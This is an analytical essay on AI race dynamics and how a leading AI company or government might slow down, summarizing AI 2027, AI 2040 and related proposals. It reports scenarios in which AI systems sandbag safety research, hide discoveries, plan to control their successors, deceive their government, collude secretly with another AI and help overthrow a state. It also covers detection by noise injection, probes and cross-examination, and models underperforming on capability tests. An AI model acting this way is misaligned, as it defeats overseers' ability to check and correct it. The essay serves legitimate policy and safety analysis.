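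Distillation needs a fair amount of compute and works only on models that outsiders can use. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. One possible reason is that publicly sold American models refuse many dangerous requests, which leaves few good answers to copy. AISI and CAISI turned those safeguards off for their comparison. A company that kept its best model entirely in-house would be safe from distillation but would give up the income from selling it.

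Keeping a model unreleased would not protect it from theft. A model's weights are the learned numbers that hold its abilities, and anyone who copies them has the model itself. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that security at frontier companies had fallen behind the strategic value of the weights, and thought many laboratories still protected themselves more like universities or start-ups. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) likewise describes laboratory security as far below what it would take to stop a determined attack by a foreign state, with serious gaps in both cyber and physical protection.

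*America's Superintelligence Project* also warns about insiders, noting that many researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals and that the Chinese government recruits sources through family and financial ties. But a tie to China is not evidence that a particular researcher has leaked anything, and a laboratory that excluded all Chinese nationals would lose much of its talent, which could shorten its lead more than the leaks do.

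Ideas also spread in more ordinary ways. Researchers who change employers still know which methods worked and which failed, and no security system can erase that knowledge. Published papers spread methods to everyone at once, though the leader can choose what to release. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released an open-weight model that scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, and two days later it released the closed GPT-5, which scores 150. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, explains that AI 2040 would steer progress towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once it has spread.

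Moving faster does little to lengthen a company's lead if a rival regularly steals its models. Suppose a company's research is twelve months ahead of a rival's, but the rival steals its newest weights every three months. The rival is at most about three months behind, plus the time it takes to get the stolen model running. If the company doubles its speed, the stolen models also improve twice as fast. The company reaches dangerous capabilities sooner, but its lead is still only about three months.

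A leading company whose rivals copy its models would lose less of its lead by slowing down than it might fear. A rival that only copies can never overtake it, and gets nothing new while the company makes no progress. The danger is a rival that can also develop the stolen model further on its own. How far that rival gets depends on its compute, because stealing the weights does not give it the chips to run millions of copies or train a successor. A company with poor security would therefore probably lengthen its lead more by spending money on security than on speed. Better security also makes distillation and theft harder for every rival, domestic or foreign.

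### Export controls

Chips are much harder to copy than weights or ideas. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company makes the lithography machines those factories need. American export controls restrict sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic argues for tightening the controls and illustrates what depends on them by describing two futures.

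In the first future, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls and stopped most distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a much more capable model, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, their allies buy American systems, and the lead discourages aggression.

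In the second future, Washington has done nothing more, or has loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers gain access to critical systems in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres running cheap, good-enough models spread through poorer countries.

The argument depends on how much compute matters. More chips let a company train larger models and run more of the experiments that researchers use to find better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research, more chips also let a company run more AI researchers. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the chips Huawei makes have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

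The gap in models is only about half a year, which is odd given how large the gap in chips is. Anthropic attributes this to evasion of the American chip controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is lawful because the controls cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the bill was still waiting in the Senate in May.

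The best evidence that the chip controls have some effect is that executives at leading Chinese companies have named the shortage of chips as a main constraint and blamed the controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of having American chips "huge, really huge". These executives want to buy the chips, so they have a motive to complain, but they would have little to complain about if the controls did nothing.

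Critics of export controls argue that they lead Chinese engineers to do more with less compute and push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Chinese algorithmic improvements have not made up for the missing compute, and that China was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. China still lacks the most advanced lithography and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic's reply is good for the next few years but weaker for a plan that has to last a decade.

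The other explanation for the half-year gap is that following is easier than leading, because a follower knows what is possible and can skip dead ends. In that case, closing every loophole would lengthen the lead by less than Anthropic hopes. Nobody can tell the two explanations apart while smuggling and distillation continue. Anthropic says only that a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible. It also sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, so it would profit from the policies it recommends.

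A longer lead helps safety only if the leader uses it to make AI safer. The first future is mostly about rules, markets and military advantage, and nobody in it slows down. Anthropic does argue that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety work and make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that Chinese companies currently take less care over safety. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a CAISI test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models.

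Controls may also make the rival more hostile. Under the racing rule, if controls double a lead from six months to twelve but also double the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader can maintain exactly the same level of safety as before. The controls would also have to widen the lead enough that a very hostile rival sees no point in taking a chance on a risky technology. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a large American lead to make Beijing more willing to discuss safety. Even the AI Futures Project, which wants a deal with China above all, recommends enforcing the existing controls, according to Hamamoto.

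### Sabotage

A government can also widen its lead by damaging the rival's AI programme. AI 2040 calls this Plan B and gives a short scenario of how it might go.

In one scenario, the American president announces a coalition in 2029. Countries that join and follow its rules get access to frontier AI and a share of the benefits, and the president declares that the others "will become our adversaries". The government then merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the main American laboratories into a single project under the president's control. This ends the race between American companies, so the project can use the whole lead over China, which no company could do alone.

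In the scenarios for Plans B, C and D, other countries ask how they can check that the United States is keeping to its own rules, but Washington will not let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this refusal is why negotiations with China fail in these scenarios. The two sides begin with cyberattacks and move on to physical sabotage, each escalating because it fears that the other will get there first. By 2031 the president's advisers are pressing for one of two bad options, either handing further development over to American AIs before anyone is sure of them or moving closer to war.

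Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimates that takeoff would last about one year in a near-full-speed race, about two with cyberattacks and disruption of supplies, and about three if physical attacks were added. He stresses that he isn't confident in the precise numbers. On these estimates, sabotage that included physical attacks would gain about two years, roughly what Anthropic hopes to get from export controls and measures against distillation.

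The authors have "complicated" feelings about Plan B. A well-run version might allow a longer slowdown than a leading company could manage by itself, but they consider even that version much worse than a verified deal or an indefinite halt, because the risk of war is high. They also fear that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown, which would leave all the dangers of the race while concentrating power further and bringing conflict sooner. This is a serious worry because the sabotage appeals to generals and politicians who want to beat China, and they have no particular reason to want the slowdown afterwards.

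Merging the laboratories into one project under one president creates the kind of concentrated power that makes some people distrust international agreements, and in Plan B no other country can inspect the project. The merger also raises the damage from a theft. If the project's security is as weak as that of today's laboratories, one successful theft would give the rival the combined work of all of them.

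### Deterrence without a treaty

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, either quietly, by spoiling a training run, or openly, by bombing a data centre. Each state would know this, so none would make the attempt. The three think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position, even if they don't realise it.

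In Plan B the leader attacks to widen its lead, but here the followers threaten to attack if the leader pulls too far ahead. A long lead is therefore worth less, because the leader could not safely use it to sprint to superintelligence. To keep the arrangement stable, the proposal recommends that governments tell each other which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and monitor each other's AI facilities, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

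For the threat to work, a state has to notice a dangerous project in time, and AI 2040's critics pointed out that nothing like radar exists for detecting training runs. Supporters of deterrence can answer that large data centres, which Kokotajlo's team estimates hold about 99% of the compute that matters for AI, are visible from space because of their size and power supply. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. To find out, a state needs spies or hackers in the laboratory. Poor security helps, because governments that can see into each other's projects are less likely to panic. A leader that starts protecting its weights properly keeps more of its lead but leaves its rivals guessing about what it is doing.

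The threat also needs a line that everybody recognises, which is hard to draw because AI takes over research gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a definite event. Governments can reduce misunderstanding by saying in advance what they will not tolerate. But they have to choose something a rival can observe, such as the size of a data centre, and a company with better algorithms can do more with the same data centre. If the line is vague, a state may stay well back because it does not know exactly where the line is. But a confident state may be tempted to test a vague line, and a nervous one may decide that its rival has already crossed it.

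Defenders of attacking a rival's AI project can point to options short of open war. A government that corrupts a training run may never have to admit it, and a strike on a remote data centre may kill few people. Plan B gives a plausible scenario of how this could fail, in which both sides start with cyberattacks and end up near war. Quiet sabotage is also weak as a threat. If the victim takes it for a software fault, it does not realise it is being threatened and tries again. If it recognises the attack, it repairs the damage, protects the next project better and perhaps hides it. In Plan A, by contrast, both sides agree to the threat beforehand.

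Nuclear deterrence has lasted because neither side could make itself safe from the other's missiles. A leader in AI, however, might use its systems to protect its data centres and networks until sabotage no longer worked. A follower that expects this has a reason to strike while it still can, and that reason grows stronger as the lead lengthens.

Anthropic and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether a lead deters or provokes aggression. In Anthropic's first future, an overwhelming American lead deters it. AI 2040 gives the danger of a third world war as one of its main reasons for rejecting a near-full-speed race, because China, Russia, India and others would see an intelligence explosion coming and fear domination. Both could be right at different times, if a lead is most dangerous while it is large enough to frighten rivals but too small to stop them from acting. A leader that slows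 down in that period gives its rivals less reason to attack, provided they can see that it has slowed.

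## A leading company slows down near the end

A company that pauses uses up its lead. If its nearest rival is two months behind and it pauses for three months today, the rival overtakes it, and it has no lead left when AI becomes dangerous. Most plans for a leader that slows down alone therefore have it keep racing for now and stop shortly before AI systems become able to take over. Some writers call that final period crunch time.

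### When to slow down

An early pause by one careful company delays dangerous AI only a little, because its rivals carry on. The company also falls behind, which leaves the most dangerous systems to be built by people who care less about safety. Even a pact among all the leading American companies has this problem if they slow down too early, because they use up their lead over everyone outside the pact. Once a pause ends, companies may also make up some of the lost progress, so dangerous AI would arrive somewhat later but the last stretch, when extra time is most useful, would be shorter.

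A late pause also gets more help from AI. Suppose a company can pause for five months. If today's AI makes safety research 1.5 times as fast, the pause yields as much as seven and a half months of unaided work. If the company waits until AI makes the research ten times as fast, the same five months yield more than four years' worth. These speeds are invented, but it is hard to dispute that later AI would help more. The gain eventually runs out, because people have to understand the results before they can rely on them. If staff can check only ten times as much work as they could produce themselves, going from AI that works ten times as fast to AI that works fifty times as fast adds danger but little usable research.

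There are decent arguments for slowing down earlier. Followers that copy the leader also slow down when it does, so a delay shortens its lead by less than the length of the delay. Some researchers also expect political effects. When the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public, they had almost no direct effect on the pace of research, but more people took the danger seriously. A company that shut down its own frontier work might have a similar effect, since sceptics often ask why anyone who fears AI is building it. Foreign governments might also be more willing to trust a country that had already given something up.

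Distillation and theft are evidence for the first of these arguments. The political argument is a guess, because no leading company has stopped long enough to test it. Only a large political effect would make up for losing the whole lead, though a smaller one might justify a short early pause.

Waiting to slow down works only if the company recognises the dangerous stage when it comes. Optimists expect to see models that are close to having dangerous abilities about a year beforehand. But a model with hidden goals might deliberately do badly on the tests for those abilities. The case for waiting also weakens as the dangerous stage gets nearer. If Kokotajlo's median date of late 2028 for fully automated AI research is right, the company would be saving its lead for only about two years.

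### A pause with two months to spare

Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe such a pause in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario. To write it, they started from a situation that was already going badly and worked out what would most likely leave people in control. The ending is a forecast of how things might go right, and they don't endorse many of the choices in it.

*AI 2027* begins with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. The main Chinese project, DeepCent, trails by about six months. China then steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, and by autumn 2027 DeepCent is two months behind.

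By then OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4's training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, which it rewarded only where the trainers could check it. Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own. It does most of its work well but holds back on the small part of safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

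The company's evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. When an older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover when its work gives no reason for them. Either result alone could have an innocent explanation.

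The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and design something more transparent. The executives are interested but hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. Someone then leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, which also worries about how powerful the company has become, sets up an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. The chief executive proposes a compromise: extra safety training and better monitoring while development continues at almost full speed.

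The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and an AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies had used to exchange thoughts, so they have to write to each other in plain English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who add new points of view and increase the project's expertise fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the number of experienced alignment researchers inside the project before this at about ten.

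The enlarged team then takes frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolates them, and questions each about the same past research. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. Using a lie detector trained on Agent-4's earlier lies, the team learns that the model had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of neural networks and had hidden the discovery. This convinces the company's leaders, who shut Agent-4 down.

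Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English, and the developers avoid training it to make that reasoning look good. It still has the wrong goals, but people can read its plans. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The leader loses ground because its rival keeps working during the investigation and because the leader goes back to a weaker model.

In November the president protects the lead by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He closes the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, while China has 10%. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the companies' leaders make this possible by not suing and by accepting token payments instead of astronomical ones. In return,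 the leaders and many of their staff join the merged project.

By December DeepCent has caught up anyway. OpenBrain now depends on having five times as much compute. Compute matters more than before because AIs do all the research on both sides, and a brilliant human idea can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. The two projects are also attacking each other's computers. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's account, American attacks and the precautions DeepCent takes against them slow DeepCent by about 25%.

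By January the researchers have found a training method that gives a model the intended goals, after trying many methods and reading each resulting model's thoughts to see what went wrong. The new model, Safer-2, has readable thoughts, is trustworthy, and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. In February its successor, Safer-3, makes research 200 times as fast, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's model. By then American sabotage is slowing the Chinese project by 40%. In April OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence. Some researchers beg for more time to check it, since AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe, but they get none because DeepCent is too close.

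The company solves alignment in roughly three months, which Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours is nowhere near enough time. He and his co-authors admit that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and needs a good deal of luck. Part of that luck is catching Agent-4. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that nobody would catch a model like it, because it is already somewhat superhuman at the kind of work involved.

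The ending is also a weak example of a company slowing down on its own. The government provides the committee, shuts down domestic competition and damages the foreign project. In AI 2040's terms, the ending combines Plan C with a good deal of Plan C+ and Plan B. The two-month lead covers the first weeks of the pause, and after that OpenBrain depends on other companies' chips.

### The treaty at the end

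China asks for a mutual slowdown in December 2027, just after the two projects have become equally advanced. Diplomats discuss a joint research project, an international regulator, and tamper-proof devices that would report what each chip was doing. Engineers on both sides think inspection could work. But neither government trusts the other or wants to appear to give in, so they reach no agreement.

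By the summer of 2028 the United States and China both have superintelligent AIs, and the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. American diplomats tell Chinese leaders this and offer to prove it if allowed to examine the model's weights. The leaders suspect a trick and agree only to run a set of tests in their own data centres. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it has by then been in charge of security there for some time.

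DeepCent-2 then secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits that it doesn't care about China and offers to betray the country for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs divide these resources according to their relative strength. They don't trust each other, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the bargain, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. They also write a public treaty that gives both governments almost everything they want. The mechanism that enforces the treaty also enforces the secret bargain. Safer-4 reports all of this truthfully to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty.

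Both governments sign and start replacing their chips under standard international monitoring. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run the new AI, a government would have to win a civil war at home before it could attack the other country. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the two sides can replace the most important chips first, so that each soon has a lot to lose by breaking the agreement.

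In this ending, the United States and China agree on which AIs their chips may run, which is international cooperation. But the agreement comes three months after superintelligence, so it gives safety research no extra time, and OpenBrain has already made its own AI safe without it. The ending relies on the treaty to end the race and to deal with the remaining problems, which are the misaligned AI in China and the risk of war.

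The agreement would probably not reassure a Chinese reader. In the story, Beijing signs because its own AI has deceived it, and around 2030 the superintelligences on both sides help bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup they had planned for years. A government that expected this outcome would have a strong reason to sabotage the leader long before 2028, or to press harder for a real agreement while its own people were still negotiating.

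Americans might have doubts too, because the Oversight Committee, made up of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, has the final say over what the superintelligence does. The story's main safeguard is that all members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the AI. The story leaves open whether the committee eventually hands its power to Congress or keeps it.

### Plan C

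Plan C in AI 2040, written a year later by mostly the same people, is a less hopeful account of the same idea. In Hamamoto's outline, the American president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to company heads, China and other governments. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push hard for a deal that would prevent an intelligence explosion and let countries like them run their own frontier projects. The talks then fail over inspections, as they do in Plan B.

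When AI is about to fully automate AI research, the leading American company grudgingly pauses. Its competitors catch up and China narrows the gap. The companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their compute on safety research and still move comfortably faster than China. AI goes back to improving itself. The scenario refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for what might happen next.

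A pause uses up a company's lead in time and has to end when the lead does. The companies have switched to using up an advantage in speed by setting aside a fixed share of compute, which they can keep doing for as long as the advantage lasts.

Suppose a company has *r* times as much compute as its rival and uses a share *f* of it for safety. If equal compute produces equal progress, the company stays at least as fast as the rival as long as (1 − *f*)*r* ≥ 1, so *f* can be at most 1 − 1/*r*. A 20% share requires only 1.25 times the rival's compute. The limit would be 80% with the five-to-one advantage of the merged American project in 2028, and 50% with OpenBrain's own two-to-one advantage.

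Setting aside 20% looks modest on these figures, but an individual company might still hesitate to do it. If its nearest American competitor has about as much compute, *r* in the same formula is close to 1 and the company can give up almost nothing without falling behind. The companies in Plan C measure themselves against China, which makes sense only if they all set aside a similar share. The formula also leaves out copying, which lets a rival that steals or distils the leader's work progress faster than its own compute would allow.

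The paper calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". It predicts that the safety teams would be understaffed and hurried and would overrate their own results, and that a few extra months probably would not make up for this. The gain may be even smaller, since Lifland estimates that takeoff would last about 1.1 years under Plan C, only about five weeks longer than in a near-full-speed race. His estimate is low partly because the project counts any slowdown of a month or more by a leading company as Plan C if there is no domestic regulation. A company that slowed down for six months would do better than his typical case.

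### A roadmap for the last few months

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2040, have worked out in more detail how a company in this position should use its time. Their alignment roadmap is a rough draft that they describe as internal research notes. It advises companies on how to make the best of limited resources, but Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to act much less reasonably in practice.

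This scenario assumes that a responsible company is in front. Its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but they lean towards carrying on and will run a large risk to win. If the company stopped, competitors at home or abroad would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The gaps measured in 2026 fall within that range, though the gap between American companies is at the bottom of it.

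Greenblatt and Larsen divide the period into four phases:

| Phase | When it starts | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Gets ready while AIs are too weak to take over and too weak to transform safety research |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes research labour about three times as fast | Guards against AIs that may be scheming, and gets as much good safety work out of them as it can |
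| Pause | AIs have the general ability to run AI research and safety work | Stops raising general ability and works on making the AIs trustworthy enough for a handoff |
| After the handoff | The company lets AIs manage further development | Leaves the strategy to the AIs, which build their successors and deal with rivals |

Only the AIs' general ability determines when the pause starts. By then, they could do all the work of managing AI development if they also had the right goals and specific skills, but the company can't yet rely on either. During the pause, it tries to correct their goals and improve the skills that safety work needs, without raising their general ability.

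Slowing down here gives the company the most capable AI helpers it can have without going past the point where it could hand over. It also lets researchers study systems close to the ones they will have to trust. If the company slowed down earlier, it would use up part of its lead working with weaker helpers and would still have to reach that point afterwards, perhaps in a hurry. If it slowed down later, it would be running AIs more dangerous than the job requires, and human understanding would probably limit the research anyway.

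The argument assumes that the company can reach this point without a disaster. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some extra risk on the way there in exchange for more time at the stage where they think time matters most. A company that doubted it could keep its AIs under control for that long should stop sooner. So should one with an unusually long lead, since it has time to pause more than once.

If China's progress comes mostly from models and methods leaked from American laboratories, American companies that agree to slow down together can drop to whatever pace China would manage by itself and keep most of their lead. China would struggle to overtake them while relying on their work. This requires coordination between the American companies, which a single company can't provide.

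A company might also go past the usual stopping point because it is confident that its method for preventing scheming will work in smarter models, or because it wants stronger AI for a different purpose, such as sabotage under Plan B. Or its safety team might have no power to stop the company, in which case the team has to prepare for a handoff as best it can while the models keep improving.

The company will probably find this stage hard to recognise. A model may do safety research badly on purpose, as in AI 2027's story. If the company plans to pause once AIs can do that research well enough, a scheming model could delay the pause by appearing less competent than it is.

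Greenblatt and Larsen expect that real companies will raise their models' ability too fast, and will put off the handoff too long because they want people to remain in charge. As development speeds up, people will be too slow to follow it, and AIs will end up making the decisions without anybody having chosen to let them. A deliberate handoff after a period of preparation seems safer to Greenblatt and Larsen than this drift, though they accept that in practice there may be no single moment of handing over.

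### Why some of the lead has to survive

The company should end the pause with some of its lead left. After the handoff, the AIs have the difficult job of building successors that are more capable and at least as trustworthy, and those successors must do the same. Greenblatt's condition for a good handoff is that the first AIs be aligned, wise and competent enough for each generation to improve on the last in these respects. If competitors have caught up by the handoff, the AIs will have to rush their successors under the same competitive pressure that the company's staff faced.

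The time left after the pause can be short by human standards. A company with a seven-month lead might pause for six months and hand over to its AIs with one month left. If those AIs think 50 times as fast as people, they can do about four years of thinking in that month. They couldn't fit in four years of experiments, because experiments depend on compute. Rivals' AIs will also be getting faster. With a two-month lead, the same proportions give a pause of about seven weeks and leave about nine days.

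Greenblatt and Larsen write that a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their own plan, since the company has too few resources for a high degree of safety and will sometimes have to proceed at substantial risk because its competitors are even riskier. The word "arguably" reflects a disagreement between them. According to Hamamoto, Larsen puts the chance of takeover under Plan C at about 70% and Greenblatt at about 20%. The plan makes sense only in comparison with a careless leader or rival.

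They also want the company to use its AIs during this period to gain more time. The AIs could design better devices for checking what a data centre is doing, look for hidden computing projects, or demonstrate dangerous abilities to officials who doubt them. Verification research is a particularly good use because people can test much of it by having one team try to break what another has built. This work makes an agreement easier to reach. A company that starts on Plan C would ideally help its government move to Plan A.

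Greenblatt and Larsen also list weapons research, because a government that could destroy a rival's data centres would have a longer lead. They acknowledge that this is dangerous in itself, and more dangerous if AIs take control of the weapons.

If alignment turns out to be so difficult that the handoff looks hopeless, the company needs an alternative. One possibility is whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, so that people could work as fast as AIs and wouldn't have to trust them. The roadmap includes a very tentative guess that this would take three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous effort, perhaps costing trillions of dollars. A company with at most twelve months couldn't finish in time unless a government or an agreement gave it longer.

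### Then what?

A leading company that pauses will still have rivals when the pause ends. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern puts this problem to people who want the United States to race China. Gwern imagines that the United States gets artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, a year or two before China. Other countries then know that AGI is possible and have some idea of how to build it, so they declare an emergency and start to catch up. Gwern asks what the United States would do in the meantime.

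The winner of an AI race would have only unattractive choices. It could hack the rival's AI programme on a huge scale, or try to persuade the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes to enforce the ban. It could sell or give the technology to its rival. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth before the other side has the same technology. Gwern suspects that governments would drift into whichever option was easiest at the time, and asks supporters of racing which one they have in mind and why anyone would carry it out.

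Gwern compares this with the Manhattan Project. Its leaders began it to beat Hitler and continued after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Once the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union and others immediately wanted one. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear strike on Moscow before the Soviets could catch up. That might in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but nobody was going to do it, and Gwern thinks the country would have been better off never putting itself in that position.

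A leader that has slowed down faces a harder version of the problem than Gwern's racer does, because it has used up most of the year in which it was supposed to act. But it has a more trustworthy AI to help it. Greenblatt and Larsen write that after the handoff the people in the company no longer need an overall strategy. This sounds a lot like the answer Gwern dismisses in advance, that the winner will ask its AIs for ideas. Gwern objects that this fails if the only plans left are the ones people were already unwilling to carry out. The roadmap does, however, describe four ways the story could end without anyone building a misaligned superintelligence.

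The first possibility is that the leader solves alignment with a method that keeps working for smarter systems, and gives it to everybody. Rivals adopt the method because they give up little by using it, and the world ends up with many aligned AIs controlled by different groups. This is the best answer to Gwern, since nobody has to defeat their rivals. It works in the racing model too, where a leader with even a tiny lead can be fully safe if full safety takes almost no extra time. But it depends on rivals having little to give up and trusting the method. The Chinese leaders in the 2028 story rejected accurate American advice about their own AI because they thought it was a trick.

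If the method still takes a lot of extra resources, competitors who are racing hard won't use it, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect those competitors' AIs to go rogue with high probability. The leader might then try to outrun everyone, first in software and then in advanced manufacturing. Gwern's argument depends on followers catching up within a year or two, but a small lead might keep growing if AI speeds up its own development enough. After its pause, OpenBrain pulls ahead of DeepCent again only because it has five times the compute. A leader without that advantage could easily lose if safety work kept slowing it down but not its rivals.

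In a third ending, the leading company could persuade the government to bar its competitors from building advanced AI, or to make all of them use the expensive safety method. Either rule would work against domestic rivals, though the first would give one company a monopoly over the most powerful technology in the world. Neither would bind a company in another country unless that country's government agreed, which would be international cooperation.

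The leader could also stop its competitors by force or stealth. Greenblatt and Larsen mention as possible outcomes hacking, hidden loyalties planted in other companies' AIs, an army built by the company, and persuasion so strong that the company in effect takes over the world. These are close to what Gwern expects no government to authorise. They also bring back the danger that a rival will see them coming and strike first.

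Gwern's challenge therefore leaves one comfortable ending, which depends on alignment requiring few resources. A company with more compute might outrun its rivals for a while, at the risk of war. The other endings require either a takeover or somebody else's consent. A partial reply to the objection that asking the AIs is not a plan is that they might make a rejected option workable, for example by designing inspections that governments could trust. Something like this happens in the story in 2028, when the two governments sign the kind of treaty they could not agree on the previous winter.

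### Letting rivals overtake

A responsible leader might give up its lead, a strategy Greenblatt and Larsen call self-immolation. It would stop making its models more capable, let competitors pass it, and put all its resources into safety research and preparations for a handoff. Whoever reached the dangerous stage first could then use the results.

The company would gain much more time than any lead could give it, although its own models would gradually fall behind the ones that need to be made safe. Governments and competitors would also find it harder to dismiss its warnings as advertising or as a bid for favorable regulation, because it would have just given up its position and most of its future income.

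The main argument against doing this is that rivals probably wouldn't use the research properly, or at all. Greenblatt and Larsen think this is plausible, but they point out that a leading company has an interest in believing it. They doubt any company could take the step, because chief executives push hard to stay ahead of competitors. They also think it quite plausible that people will look back on it as the obviously right choice.

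## One government slows its own companies

A company that drops out of the AI race can't make its competitors use its safety research, but a government can set rules for all its companies at once. In domestic pacing, one state limits how fast developers on its territory may build more capable AI, whatever other states do. AI 2040 calls this Plan C+.

A slowdown required by law differs from a voluntary pause mainly in who the nearest unrestrained rival is. If the law covers all American companies, that rival is a Chinese developer roughly seven months behind, instead of another American company at most two months behind. A nervous board also can't call off the slowdown by itself. But the law doesn't bind foreign developers, so the lead over them still limits how much time the slowdown can gain.

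### Four ways to set the pace

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, a week after the open letter by AI company employees. The group worked out its four options in less than a week and calls them tentative. It would start with the simplest and move towards options that are better but harder to run.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to devote all their compute to inference, which means running finished models rather than training new ones, for outside customers. Companies would still earn money from their existing models, and any chips that customers didn't need would stand idle. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because any large training run would be a violation, whatever its purpose.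 Companies could still generate and store training data to use after the pause, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until rules that permit some training are ready.

One such rule would divide up each company's compute. For example, at least 70% would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check the split, though staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

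A company could get around the customer share by selling model time to a friendly firm, having that firm produce training data with it, and buying the data back. It could also train on the records of its customers' conversations. The group would forbid both.

The safety share is harder to police. A method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful, and the company knows far more than the regulator about which effect it wants. The group would make companies publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share, with a few exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used the share for ordinary research would then pay for research that its competitors could use for free. But a company may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which makes the experiments less relevant to its real models. The group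 suggests starting the share at about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raising it once the arrangement works.

This split would slow companies a great deal. The group assumes that safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, for a total of 10%. If equal compute produces equal progress, a company under this rule would need five times the compute of a rival that spends half its compute on capabilities to keep pace with it. The government would therefore have to measure capabilities and adjust the shares. Companies might train their models to do badly on the government's tests. To catch this, auditors could give a model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and have AI search the company's records for signs of cheating.

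Instead of dividing compute, the government could limit which models may work on AI research. The group's best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows the loop in which each generation helps build the next, and it denies a model with the wrong goals an early chance to tamper with its successor. The rule has the greatest effect if takeoff would otherwise be fast. People who doubt that AI can speed up its own development that much have less reason to oppose the rule, since in their view it would slow progress only a little.

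To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether that counts as AI research. Ideally they would exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but a company could then label other research as exempt. The group would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse. The rule would then also hurt safety research, because it would take away the most capable AI helpers, which Greenblatt and Larsen want available during a pause. The rule also needs a firm definition of when training ended, or a company could keep improving an old model and count from its original date.

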